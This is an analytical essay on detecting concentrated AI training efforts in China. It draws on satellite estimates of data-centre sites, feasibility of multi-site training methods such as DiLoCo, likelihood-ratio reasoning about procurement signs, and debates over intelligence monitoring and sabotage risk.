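At first glance, China's official plan to pool computing power nationwide resembles the gathering of chips that a foreign analyst would fear. In May 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan for a national network that would make public computing power easier to use, regardless of provider or technology. CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025) reports that the ministry wanted common standards and rules for linking the systems by 2026. TechRadar's *Like with EV, China could flood its market* gives 2028 as the target for connecting public computing power across the country.

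The programme grew out of a glut of data centres backed by local governments. There were thousands of them, and many struggled to find customers, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail in July 2025. The state planning agency was assessing the whole sector, while the ministry worked with the three state telecoms companies to link the centres so that they could sell spare capacity. Chen Yili, of a state research academy, told reporters that a national cloud would take over "unified organization, orchestration, and scheduling".

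In such a system, a customer submits a job, the scheduler finds a data centre with suitable free chips, and the job runs there. A hundred centres with 1,000 idle chips each could run a hundred separate jobs this way, but they could not easily run one job across all 100,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* identifies the delay between distant sites and the mixture of Nvidia and Huawei hardware as the main obstacles. Joining a few large sites with matching chips is more realistic, but it needs dedicated links that a general market for spare capacity does not provide.

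So far, the programme looks much more like a shared market than a training cluster. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes a decades-long effort to make computing power as easy to reach as switching on a light. People's Daily Online's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the central authorities listed the network beside a national blockchain network in guidelines for modernising industry. A government preparing an urgent, secret training run would hardly need to present the programme in either way, though it could use the programme as cover.

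Irene and Nick argue in ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* that most new capacity under the older policy of moving computing westwards goes to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. If they are right, official maps of a national grid are a poor guide to where the useful chips are.

The programme could still make it easier to concentrate chips later. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide (China Daily, *Nation's smart computing scale surges*, 2026). If the monitoring covers chip types and use, officials will know which sites have thousands of matching accelerators and which customers they would have to displace. They could then assign the best few sites to one developer and leave the rest in the market. Large sites that stop selling capacity would therefore be a better sign of concentration than the growing number of small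 sites that join the programme.

### What satellites found at Horinger

The chips at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, have one owner and are close together. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were operating there. They put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000.

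To estimate how many chips the campus held, Cottier and Bye measured its cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much computing hardware that equipment could cool, and combined this with estimates of which chips Huawei had sold four months before each building opened. The campus has three zones with nearly identical buildings, but they excluded one because it has so few cooling towers. An analyst who counted only buildings would have greatly overestimated the number of AI chips there.

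By one estimate, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, assuming the American site has 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has since raised that figure to nearly 1.5 million, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%. Horinger has about the same capacity as Google's largest site in August 2024, which held the world record at the time with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. By this measure, Horinger is about two years behind.

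Horinger could still support a substantial training run. In 100 days, its chips could perform 1.0 × 10^26 operations at 15% of their peak speed, or 2.8 × 10^26 at 40%, roughly 5 to 14 times the estimate for GPT-4's training. That would require a fast network connecting the three operating buildings, which are in two separate zones, and Huawei would have to use all the chips for one job. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for both large-model training and inference, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many users.

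The pace of building does not suggest an emergency. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI expects another completed building to open in December, bringing the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents. Only one other building was under construction in August, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders can add 100 megawatts in 12 months, so Huawei could probably add buildings faster if it had enough chips to fill them.

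Cottier and Bye name two Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. One of them, a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, now looks considerably larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts it at 123,000 H100-equivalents and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. The operator, VNET, has said the campus is designed for large language models and handles requests related to training. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may own and use the chips but labels this speculative.

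If the campus reaches 388,000 H100-equivalents, it could do between 5 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. The extra 265,000 would equal about 30% of the computing power Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 chips. That would be a notable share of a scarce supply for one company, although ByteDance could easily want it for its chatbot and cloud customers. The projection also seems to depend mainly on how fast the buildings go up, and China may not have enough chips to fill them.

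### What the databases leave out

Epoch AI's database of data centres covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that most of the sites are American and that the researchers often do not know who uses a site or how much of it. They find sites through news, company announcements and satellite images, so they may miss small or obscure ones. They also say that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

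In the database, Epoch AI groups buildings into one site if they have a common owner or operator and are usually less than 10 kilometres apart. It states that these buildings "may or may not be networked together", so a growing site is weak evidence of a growing cluster. An older database, which supplied the data for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, tracks more than 500 individual clusters but covers even less of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* notes that the names of Chinese systems in it are hidden and their specifications rounded, so an outsider cannot use it to follow a particular Chinese cluster from year to year.

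Estimates of the chips at each site also depend on estimates of who owns which chips. The website Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists about 213,000 H20s, equivalent to only 32,000 H100s, at Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing. That would be about a seventh of all the H20s China imported, and it is the best public indication so far that a buyer gathered many of them in one place. But when Epoch AI does not know which chips a site has, it infers the type from the owner's purchases. If it did that here, the figure shows only that Alibaba's H20s could plausibly be at Zhangbei, not that anyone has seen them there.

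Analysts also have no agreed total for China's data-centre capacity to compare the sites with. Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. An analyst can describe a campus quite well and still be unsure whether it has a tenth of the country's AI chips or a thirtieth.

### What real concentration would look like

In the fictional *AI 2027*, almost half of China's AI computing power goes to one collective. ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, so half would be 900,000, more than seven times the current estimate for Ulanqab. Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have about 13% of ChinaTalk's total, split between at least two owners. Their true share is probably lower because the national stock has grown since that count.

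Even 200,000 H100-equivalents could match Grok 4's training compute in about 75 days at 40% of peak, if one developer obtained them and kept nearly all of them on one job. An outsider might first notice a site receiving far more than its usual share of new chips while other large buyers waited. Orders for the top layer of the network would follow, perhaps with a substation or cooling plant too large for the operator's announced customers. Each sign has ordinary explanations, but these are harder to believe when the signs appear together, especially if cloud companies also begin turning customers away.

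DeepSeek's reported order of Huawei chips for its new data centre in Inner Mongolia comes closest to an announced concentration. They could form one of the largest known clusters of Huawei chips, according to AInauten's *DeepSeek Plans Big Huawei AI Chip Order to Power New Data Center*. DeepSeek would control the chips and keep them in one place. But the chips are still only planned, no public source describes the network, and the site would have only about as much computing power as Horinger has today.

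A developer's account of a finished training run can show that chips worked together. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese companies can already use tens of thousands of domestic chips together for one job. It would also mean that a delivery company built a cluster of that size for commercial reasons, so finding another one should not cause much alarm.

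Public evidence therefore shows that Chinese companies are building larger sites and that at least one developer wants a large site of its own. There is no public evidence that anyone is taking chips from rival companies, or that a large share of the national stock is being used for one model. The evidence is too incomplete to rule out a hidden cluster of around 100,000 H100-equivalents. Gathering chips on the scale described in *AI 2027* would be much harder to miss, because Huawei's other customers would notice that their chips had stopped coming.

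## Does a very large training run still need one cluster?

Searching for one enormous site makes sense only if a very large training run needs one. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5, both leading models, across several data centres. Other groups have trained smaller models over ordinary internet connections. A government that could train over such connections with 100,000 chips could leave the chips at their existing sites, and an outsider looking for a giant cluster would not find one.

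### What the chips have to exchange

DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training the model took about 235,000 steps. At each step, the chips have to average their corrections for every parameter before starting the next. If 2,000 chips completed the training in 58 days, each step lasted about 21 seconds.

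If DeepSeek had split those chips evenly between two cities, each half would have had to send the other 1.34 terabytes at every step, at two bytes per correction. The table's figures apply if the chips wait during the exchange.

| Connection | Time per exchange | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster network, 1,000 chips each sending at 400 gigabits a second | 0.03 seconds | 58 days |
| Link between cities at 100 gigabits a second | 107 seconds | 350 days |
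| Link between cities at 5 gigabits a second | 36 minutes | 16 years |

Distance causes little delay, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about five thousandths of a second. The problem is the amount of data, which a rich owner can solve by buying more fibre. With a link of 10 terabits a second, a twentieth of the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic, the split training run would take only 5% longer.

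Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a much larger case, a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's, spread across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The links between neighbouring sites would need to carry 6,000 terabits a second. Exchanging data between sites would then take 0.22 seconds of each five-second training step. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has built such a network, but Nvidia tested the same approach in May 2025 with a 340-billion-parameter model and two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

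### Exchanging less

Developers can also reduce the amount of data sent between sites. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends only the overall change to its copy since the round began. The system averages the changes from all the sites, updates the shared model and sends it back for the next round.

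The DiLoCo paper found that sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, the 36-minute exchange would come about once every three hours and lengthen the run by 20%. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the increase to 5%. Later versions of DiLoCo send the model in pieces while the chips keep working, which can avoid most of the remaining delay.

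However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If efficiency kept falling by that factor with every eightfold increase in sites, 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one site for the same result, and 10,000 would need six times as much.

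Google's newer results are more encouraging. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters with the chips in eight separate groups. In the comparison highlighted in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. The researchers also found that the method did better relative to conventional training as models grew. If that continues, the loss at 20 sites could be far smaller than the extrapolation suggests, but no one has published a test on a frontier-size model.

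The system also merges whatever updates have arrived instead of waiting for slow or broken groups of chips, which can catch up later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, splitting them into eight groups kept them doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a single group. A company might therefore spread a run across several sites for reliability, so using several sites would not by itself suggest that it was hiding the run.

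Mixing different chips in one training run could matter particularly for China, which uses many kinds. Google combined two generations of its own chips in one run without losing quality, although some groups of chips were at least 18% slower. A Chinese developer might put Nvidia chips at one site and Huawei chips at another. That would be harder because the two use different software, but each site would need to run only the software for its own chips.

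### The largest demonstrations so far

The largest published runs over slow links come from small developers who want to pool computers belonging to many people. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by up to 20 groups of eight Nvidia B200s. Each group worked alone for 20 minutes, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the model's parameters, at two bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. This cut the traffic 146-fold.

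Every Covenant group had to hold the whole model, which excluded anyone with only a few chips. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* calls this a structural limit on such runs. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, the company trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 single A100s. One A100 cannot hold a model that large, so the chips must have shared each copy and communicated more often, which may explain the lower speed in the table.

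| Run | Parameters | Arrangement | Connection | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s | Internet | Computing 82% of the time |
| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | Eight groups in four US regions | 2 to 5 gigabits a second | About as fast as at one site |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups of eight B200s | Internet | Computing 94.5% of the time |
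| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centres | Internet | About 65% of the speed at one site |

Google also reported that its run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. Douillard and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large conventional run would arrange faster links first.

The Covenant figures have a different problem, which is that the speed and the time don't match. Lidin and colleagues assume download speeds of at most 500 megabits a second and report exchanges of 70 seconds. But each update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes. The real links may have been about eight times as fast, which is close to the speed Google used. The run is therefore better evidence about ordinary data-centre connections than about home broadband.

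All these runs were tiny by frontier standards. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, and its 160 chips had about as much computing power as 400 H100s. The big companies' multi-site runs used far more chips, but connected them by fast private links over undisclosed distances. No publicly known run has connected tens of thousands of chips over slow links. A government would need to do that to train a leading model on scattered chips without building a special network.

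Epoch AI found that the size of training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. It doubts that internet runs will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies cannot collect enough chips. That would be less of an obstacle for a government, which could order companies to contribute their chips.

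### Reinforcement learning needs fewer fast links

In reinforcement learning, only the chips that update the model need a fast network. The rest generate answers for the model to learn from, which requires a recent copy of the model, and send back text, which takes up little space. Epoch AI notes that the copy can often be two to five steps out of date, so these chips can keep working while a new one arrives. Sending a new copy of a model the size of V3, at one byte per parameter, would take about 18 minutes over a 5-gigabit-per-second link. If each step took around five minutes, that delay would be just under four steps, which is within the tolerable range.

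In 2025, Prime Intellect used scattered chips to generate answers for the reinforcement learning of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Those chips did four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model. At that ratio, a reinforcement-learning stage with 100,000 chips would need only 20,000 in a tight cluster. The other 80,000 could be almost anywhere, in units as small as one server if the model fits. Eight H20s can hold DeepSeek's R1, so chips that a company bought to run a chatbot could generate answers for training without being moved.

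It is less clear how well this works for the best models. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the training method may have caused this rather than the distance. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at one site. The earlier stage of training, on existing text, still needs either fast links or a method like DiLoCo.

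### Should analysts track chips or data centres?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for focusing on chips. They imagine a state that secretly breaks a treaty by dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, about what 5,500 American homes use, and could fit inside one of the roughly 500 existing data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. They suppose that spreading out the run might cost 30% more, which a determined state would pay, but they give that figure only as an illustration.

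They also argue that watching data centres wastes effort, because most contain no AI chips and some hold government secrets. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further and would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a single problem, since inspectors would have to rule out both.

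Epoch AI expects companies to keep choosing large campuses where they can get the power. Long links between sites add points of failure, and every site needs its own permits and workers. A large campus can also run any training method that works across many sites, whereas a new method might need more communication than the long links can carry.

These positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern owners with different aims. Companies want to train quickly and cheaply, while the state Scher and Thiergart describe wants above all to avoid detection. Scher and Thiergart themselves expect large runs to take place in a few large data centres if no agreement restricts them, and they recommend monitoring both chips and sites. No treaty limits China's training runs today, so its developers have little reason to hide one from inspectors. Beijing might still spread a run across several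 sites because it feared sabotage, or because the chips were already in several companies' buildings and would take months to move.

A published training run using at least 10,000 chips, split among ten or more sites with ordinary connections, would do the most to settle whether to expect one cluster or many scattered sites. If the run were only a few per cent less efficient than one at a single site, a government in a hurry might well leave its chips where they were, but if it needed nearly twice the computing, only a government that badly wanted secrecy would split its training this way. Whatever the result, a shift towards reinforcement learning would also favour scattered chips.

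The choice of what to track also depends on what outsiders can measure. Scher and Thiergart's method starts at the factory, with the cooperation of the countries involved, and SMIC and Huawei are unlikely to give American analysts their chips' serial numbers. Estimates of smuggled chips are also very uncertain, while satellite images have given a fairly good picture of Horinger. Counting chips is better in principle, but the counts for China are still too poor to replace the search for large sites.

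### How reassuring is it to find no giant cluster?

Whether a training run needs one cluster depends on its size. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s could perform 3.4 × 10^26 operations in one cluster. Spread over 20 sites, they could do the equivalent of about 1.9 × 10^26, if the loss in efficiency is extrapolated from DiLoCo's earlier results. That is still nearly twice the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Each site would have only 5,000 chips, half the minimum size that satellites reliably reveal.

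A run of 10^27 operations, a rough estimate for the largest of 2026, would be much harder to spread across many sites. It would need about 290,000 H100s if they were all in one cluster. With 5,000 chips per site, it would need about 60 sites if spreading out caused no loss of efficiency, or about 160 sites and 800,000 chips if the loss kept growing as sites were added. Those 800,000 chips would be more than 40% of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted inside China, and other users would notice if that much became unavailable.

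Finding no large cluster is less reassuring if secret runs can use small sites instead. Suppose, for illustration, that satellite images would reveal a secret 100,000-chip cluster nine times in ten and never give a false alarm. If every secret run needed such a cluster, finding none would lower an analyst's estimate of the chance of a secret run from 10% to about 1%. If half of all secret runs would instead use small sites that the images cannot reveal, the estimate would fall only to about 6%.

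Spreading the run out also changes which purchases an analyst could hope to notice.

| Record | One cluster of 100,000 H100s | Twenty sites of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, and the memory in them | 100,000 chips | The same, or up to 1.8 times as many for an equal result |
| Optical modules within sites | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Connections between sites | None | Ordinary leased lines with DiLoCo; special fibre and switches without it |
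| Power at each site | About 120 megawatts | About 6 megawatts |

Scattering a training run would eliminate orders for the top layer of a cluster's network, which are one of the best signs that someone is gathering chips. The developer would still have to order accelerators and high-bandwidth memory, and if anything would need more chips. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods change how developers can arrange their chips without reducing the number they need, and expect export controls to stay useful for that reason.

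If a training run were split across many sites, records of who controls the chips would become more useful than records of where they are. Twenty deliveries of 5,000 identical accelerators each look like ordinary business until someone finds that one company ordered or leased them all. Internet traffic between the sites could also reveal the link, but only network operators and intelligence agencies are likely to see it. Even they might struggle to recognize it, because the groups of chips training INTELLECT-1 communicated only about every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to hide could make the exchanges less frequent or less regular.

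## How much should these signs change an analyst's mind?

An analyst who finds twenty matching deliveries, or any other possible sign of a large training run, has to ask how often that sign would appear without such a run. The table gives rough estimates for five signs. Each percentage is the chance that an outsider would notice the sign within a year if the explanation at the top of the column accounted for most of a rival's chip buying.

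| Sign | Concentrated effort | Commercial demand | Early buying | Resale | State reserve | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in chip orders | 90% | 75% | 95% | 85% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Large purchases of loose HBM | 60% | 45% | 75% | 50% | 80% | 1.0 |
| One site gets an unusual share of new chips | 70% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 3.7 |
| Orders for a network joining 100,000 chips | 60% | 15% | 5% | 1% | 2% | 6.5 |
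| Rival firms' chips pass to one developer | 50% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 20 |

Commercial demand has a weight of 50% in the likelihood ratios, early buying 30%, and resale and a state reserve 10% each. All these numbers are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably halve or double many of them.

A surge in orders barely helps an analyst tell whether a rival is pursuing a training effort, building a state reserve or meeting commercial demand. Purchases of loose memory fit a reserve slightly better than a training effort. A fast-growing site is much stronger evidence against a reserve than against commercial demand. It is 14 times as likely under a training effort as under a reserve, because stored chips don't need a data hall, but only about twice as likely under a training effort as under commercial demand.

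| Sign | Notice before a run | How easy to hide | How easy to stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in chip orders | Six months or more | Moderately; buyers can split orders, but there are few sellers | Easy; the buyer can cancel |
| Loose HBM | A year or more | Moderately; easy once China makes enough of its own | Expensive while memory is scarce |
| One site's share | Months to more than a year | Hard above 100 megawatts, easy for small sites | Expensive; it needs real power and cooling |
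| Network orders | Weeks to a few months | Easy if Huawei supplies both chips and network | Fairly cheap |
| Transfer from rivals | Weeks | Easy if the state only redirects cloud contracts | Hard; real companies must give up their chips |

The most informative sign therefore comes late and is easy to hide, but it is hard to fake. This matters because a government might stage cheaper signs to look stronger in negotiations or to make a rival waste money on a response.

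### A worked update

Suppose the analyst starts with a 2% probability that China will begin a concentrated training effort in the coming year. Starting low seems reasonable. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports say Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of Beijing's policies.

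Some evidence supports a higher figure. *AGI Memo* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, counts at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. But both are research institutes, and wanting to build AGI is much more common than being willing to take other companies' chips to do it.

The analyst then learns of a surge in chip orders and, some months later, of rival companies' chips passing to one developer.

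| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Surge in orders | 1.08 | 1 to 45 | 2.2% |
| Chips pass from rivals to one developer | 20 | 1 to 2.3 | 31% |

The surge should hardly change the analyst's mind, however many chips it involves. The transfer should change it a great deal, but a concentrated effort is still less likely than not. On the same evidence, an analyst who started at 1% would end at 18%, and one who started at 5% would end at 53%. Analysts with different starting figures can therefore agree about every sign and still disagree about whether the effort probably exists.

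The ratio of 20 applies only if the analyst knows the transfer happened. Suppose instead that the evidence is a press report, and that there is a 5% chance of a mistaken report in any year. Most such reports would be false alarms if there were no effort. The ratio falls to about 7 and the final probability to 14%. For a rare event like this, checking the report may be more useful than looking for another sign.

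Evidence can also lower the estimate. If there is a 20% chance that a government in a hurry would leave 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and a 50% chance that a government with no special programme would do so, the ratio is 0.4. That lowers the analyst's estimate from 31% to 15%.

### Signs with a shared cause

Multiplying ratios like this is correct only if the signs are independent of each other, both when an effort exists and when it doesn't. A looming export ban breaks that condition because it can lead Chinese companies to order more accelerators, buy loose memory, import chipmaking machines and rent more computing abroad, all within a few months.

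Suppose a ban is looming in half of all years. In those years, each of these four signs has a 90% chance of appearing, whether or not there is an effort. In other years, each has a 60% chance of appearing if there is an effort and a 20% chance if there is not.

| What the analyst counts | Probability with an effort | Probability without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 75% | 55% | 1.4 |
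| Four signs, multiplied as if separate | 32% | 9% | 3.5 |
| Four signs, allowing for the ban | 39% | 33% | 1.2 |

Multiplying the four signs' likelihood ratios as if the signs were independent would raise the analyst's estimate from 2% to nearly 7%, but the correct figure is 2.4%. All four signs together are weaker evidence than one alone, because seeing all four makes it very likely that a ban is looming. A looming ban would explain the signs even if there were no training effort. In this example, an analyst who already knows about the ban should ignore the signs, because they are then equally likely with or without a training effort (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1).

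Chinese buyers will probably have reasons to rush for some time. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects that if Washington enforced its controls strictly and withdrew the H200 licences, the computing power installed in the United States would rise from 6 to 12 times what Chinese companies can use in 2027. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between strict controls and a more permissive deal is more likely. That could be worse for an analyst, because buyers would fear a ban for years.

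The stronger signs can share a cause too. If one Chinese cloud company bought another, it would acquire the other's chips, might expand its main site, and would need more networking. Multiplying the ratios for all three signs would count one merger three times.

### Would the United States set off the alarm?

We can test the table on a country where the answer is better known. Suppose an analyst in Beijing had used it to study the United States in mid-2026.

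An analyst could not have missed the surge in purchases. The biggest cloud companies' infrastructure spending nearly tripled in a year, to $142 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by CIO Dive. Epoch AI calculates that the share of the world's AI computing power held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

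The analyst would also have found very large sites. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and had cost about $35 billion. SpaceX's clusters in Memphis were large enough to need the kind of network in the table. Developers were also using their competitors' chips. Anthropic got most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, which both train their own models, according to Epoch AI.

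Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the surge, the sites, the networks and the use of rivals' chips would raise the analyst's suspicion from 2% to 91%. Yet there is no public evidence that Washington had pooled the companies' chips for one training programme. In January 2025 SCSP wrote that the United States had no explicitly named national AGI programme, and that the Biden administration had preferred small pilot schemes.

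The analyst would have been right that American developers were openly pursuing AGI and that their ability to do very large training runs was growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. But this growth came from several competing companies, which also had customers to serve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing only three- to fourfold.

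The alarm is false because each developer used only a small share of the computing power. If the United States held about 72% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, OpenAI used roughly an eighth of the American total, and only about half of that went to research and training. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese collective has almost half of China's computing power. An outsider could calculate OpenAI's share because the company had disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, as Epoch AI notes. No large Chinese developer has made a comparable disclosure, so analysts lack the most useful number for China, which is the share that one developer uses.

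The test most weakens the sign with the highest ratio. Of the five leading American developers that Epoch AI tracks, at least two, OpenAI and Anthropic, got almost all their computing power from other companies. That is a false-alarm rate of at least 40%, compared with the 2.5% used to calculate the ratio of 20. At 40%, the ratio falls to 1.25, and the worked update would end below 3% instead of at 31%.

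To keep the ratio high, the analyst has to define the sign more narrowly, as rival developers giving up, for no commercial reason, chips they were using to train their own models. None of the five American developers is known to have done that. But five cases are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is as low as 2.5%. Even if it were 30%, there would be about a one-in-six chance of no false alarms in five cases. The ratio of 20 therefore depends mostly on the judgement that companies rarely give up such chips willingly.

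Watching more companies also produces more false alarms. If the 2.5% applied separately to each of 20 Chinese developers, an agency watching all of them would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in any given year.

### The "Two Moonshots" exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might respond to a warning of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called "Two Moonshots". Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion. According to Girven, each session lasted two hours, and RAND had run 52 sessions across nine AGI scenarios.

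The exercise began with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it believed it had already reached AGI.

Participants recognised that they had to judge whether such a timetable was technically believable. They wanted the government to better understand advanced AI at home and abroad, and to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a lasting advantage. Their recommendations depended heavily on what they already believed about that advantage. Those who thought it would be large favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

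Evidence about hardware could have helped them test the timetable. Half of the $200 billion would buy 4 million H200s at $25,000 each, more than four times the number Washington had approved for sale to China by May 2026. A real programme would therefore have needed extraordinary purchases, chips that Chinese companies already owned, or a later deadline. A search for the purchases could rule out only the first of these.

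The exercises are useful evidence of how people argue once they have a warning, but weaker evidence of how they would read procurement data. The intelligence agencies in the scenario had already concluded that the programme existed. In Girven's summary, China announces the programme itself, which leaves even less ambiguity. A better test of how people read the data would give half the groups the raw signs from a real programme and the other half the signs from a rush to buy chips before an export ban, then compare their recommendations.

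### More monitoring, or more caution?

IFP argued in 2026 that American intelligence agencies should develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without relying on the other country's cooperation. It wants them to learn where rivals have large numbers of chips and how rivals use them. The agencies would combine intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. IFP compares this to how the agencies track nuclear weapons material.

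IFP's main reason is that a future agreement to limit AI development would be worth little if either side could keep unreported data centres. Technical methods for checking how a declared data centre uses its chips are immature, and IFP says barely 50 people work on them worldwide. If governments needed an agreement soon, they would have to rely on intelligence.

It also recommends that the agencies put their specialists on Chinese technology in one organisation and give analysts access to all the raw intelligence. They would be expected to warn senior officials when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk. The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would set a loose precedent by creating a task force to look for signs of Chinese aggression against Taiwan, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). CNAS (2026) similarly recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and running an exercise to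 test when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing it.

Monitoring would have limits even with good intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a 10-megawatt site, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, uses about as much electricity as many factories and large hospitals. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 megawatts each. Sensors can pick up vibration and noise from cooling equipment, but they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Chips can also sit unreported in the server rooms of a declared data centre (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023), and finding them takes an inspection.

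Critics worry that governments would act on a misreading of these signs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, though the chips are for a national cloud service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. Nothing like this has happened, but the American test above suggests that the initial mistake would be easy to make.

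Better arithmetic alone would not remove the danger. If sabotage would work, it is worthwhile only when

probability of an effort × harm from missing it > probability of no effort × harm from a false alarm

If the probability of a real effort is 2.2%, attacking makes sense only if missing a real effort would be about 45 times as harmful as attacking an ordinary project, compared with a little more than twice as harmful if the probability is 31%. A leader who believes that losing the race means permanent domination by a rival might accept even the 45-fold difference, and would then attack because of a purchase surge despite knowing the evidence was weak.

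Mazarr gives two reasons to reject that calculation. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, so noticing one programme late would be less disastrous. He also argues that neither country could destroy the other's hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed and the harm from a false alarm enormous. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* takes the danger of unrestricted AI development very seriously, but it still finds that threats of sabotage rest on unclear limits that nobody can monitor.

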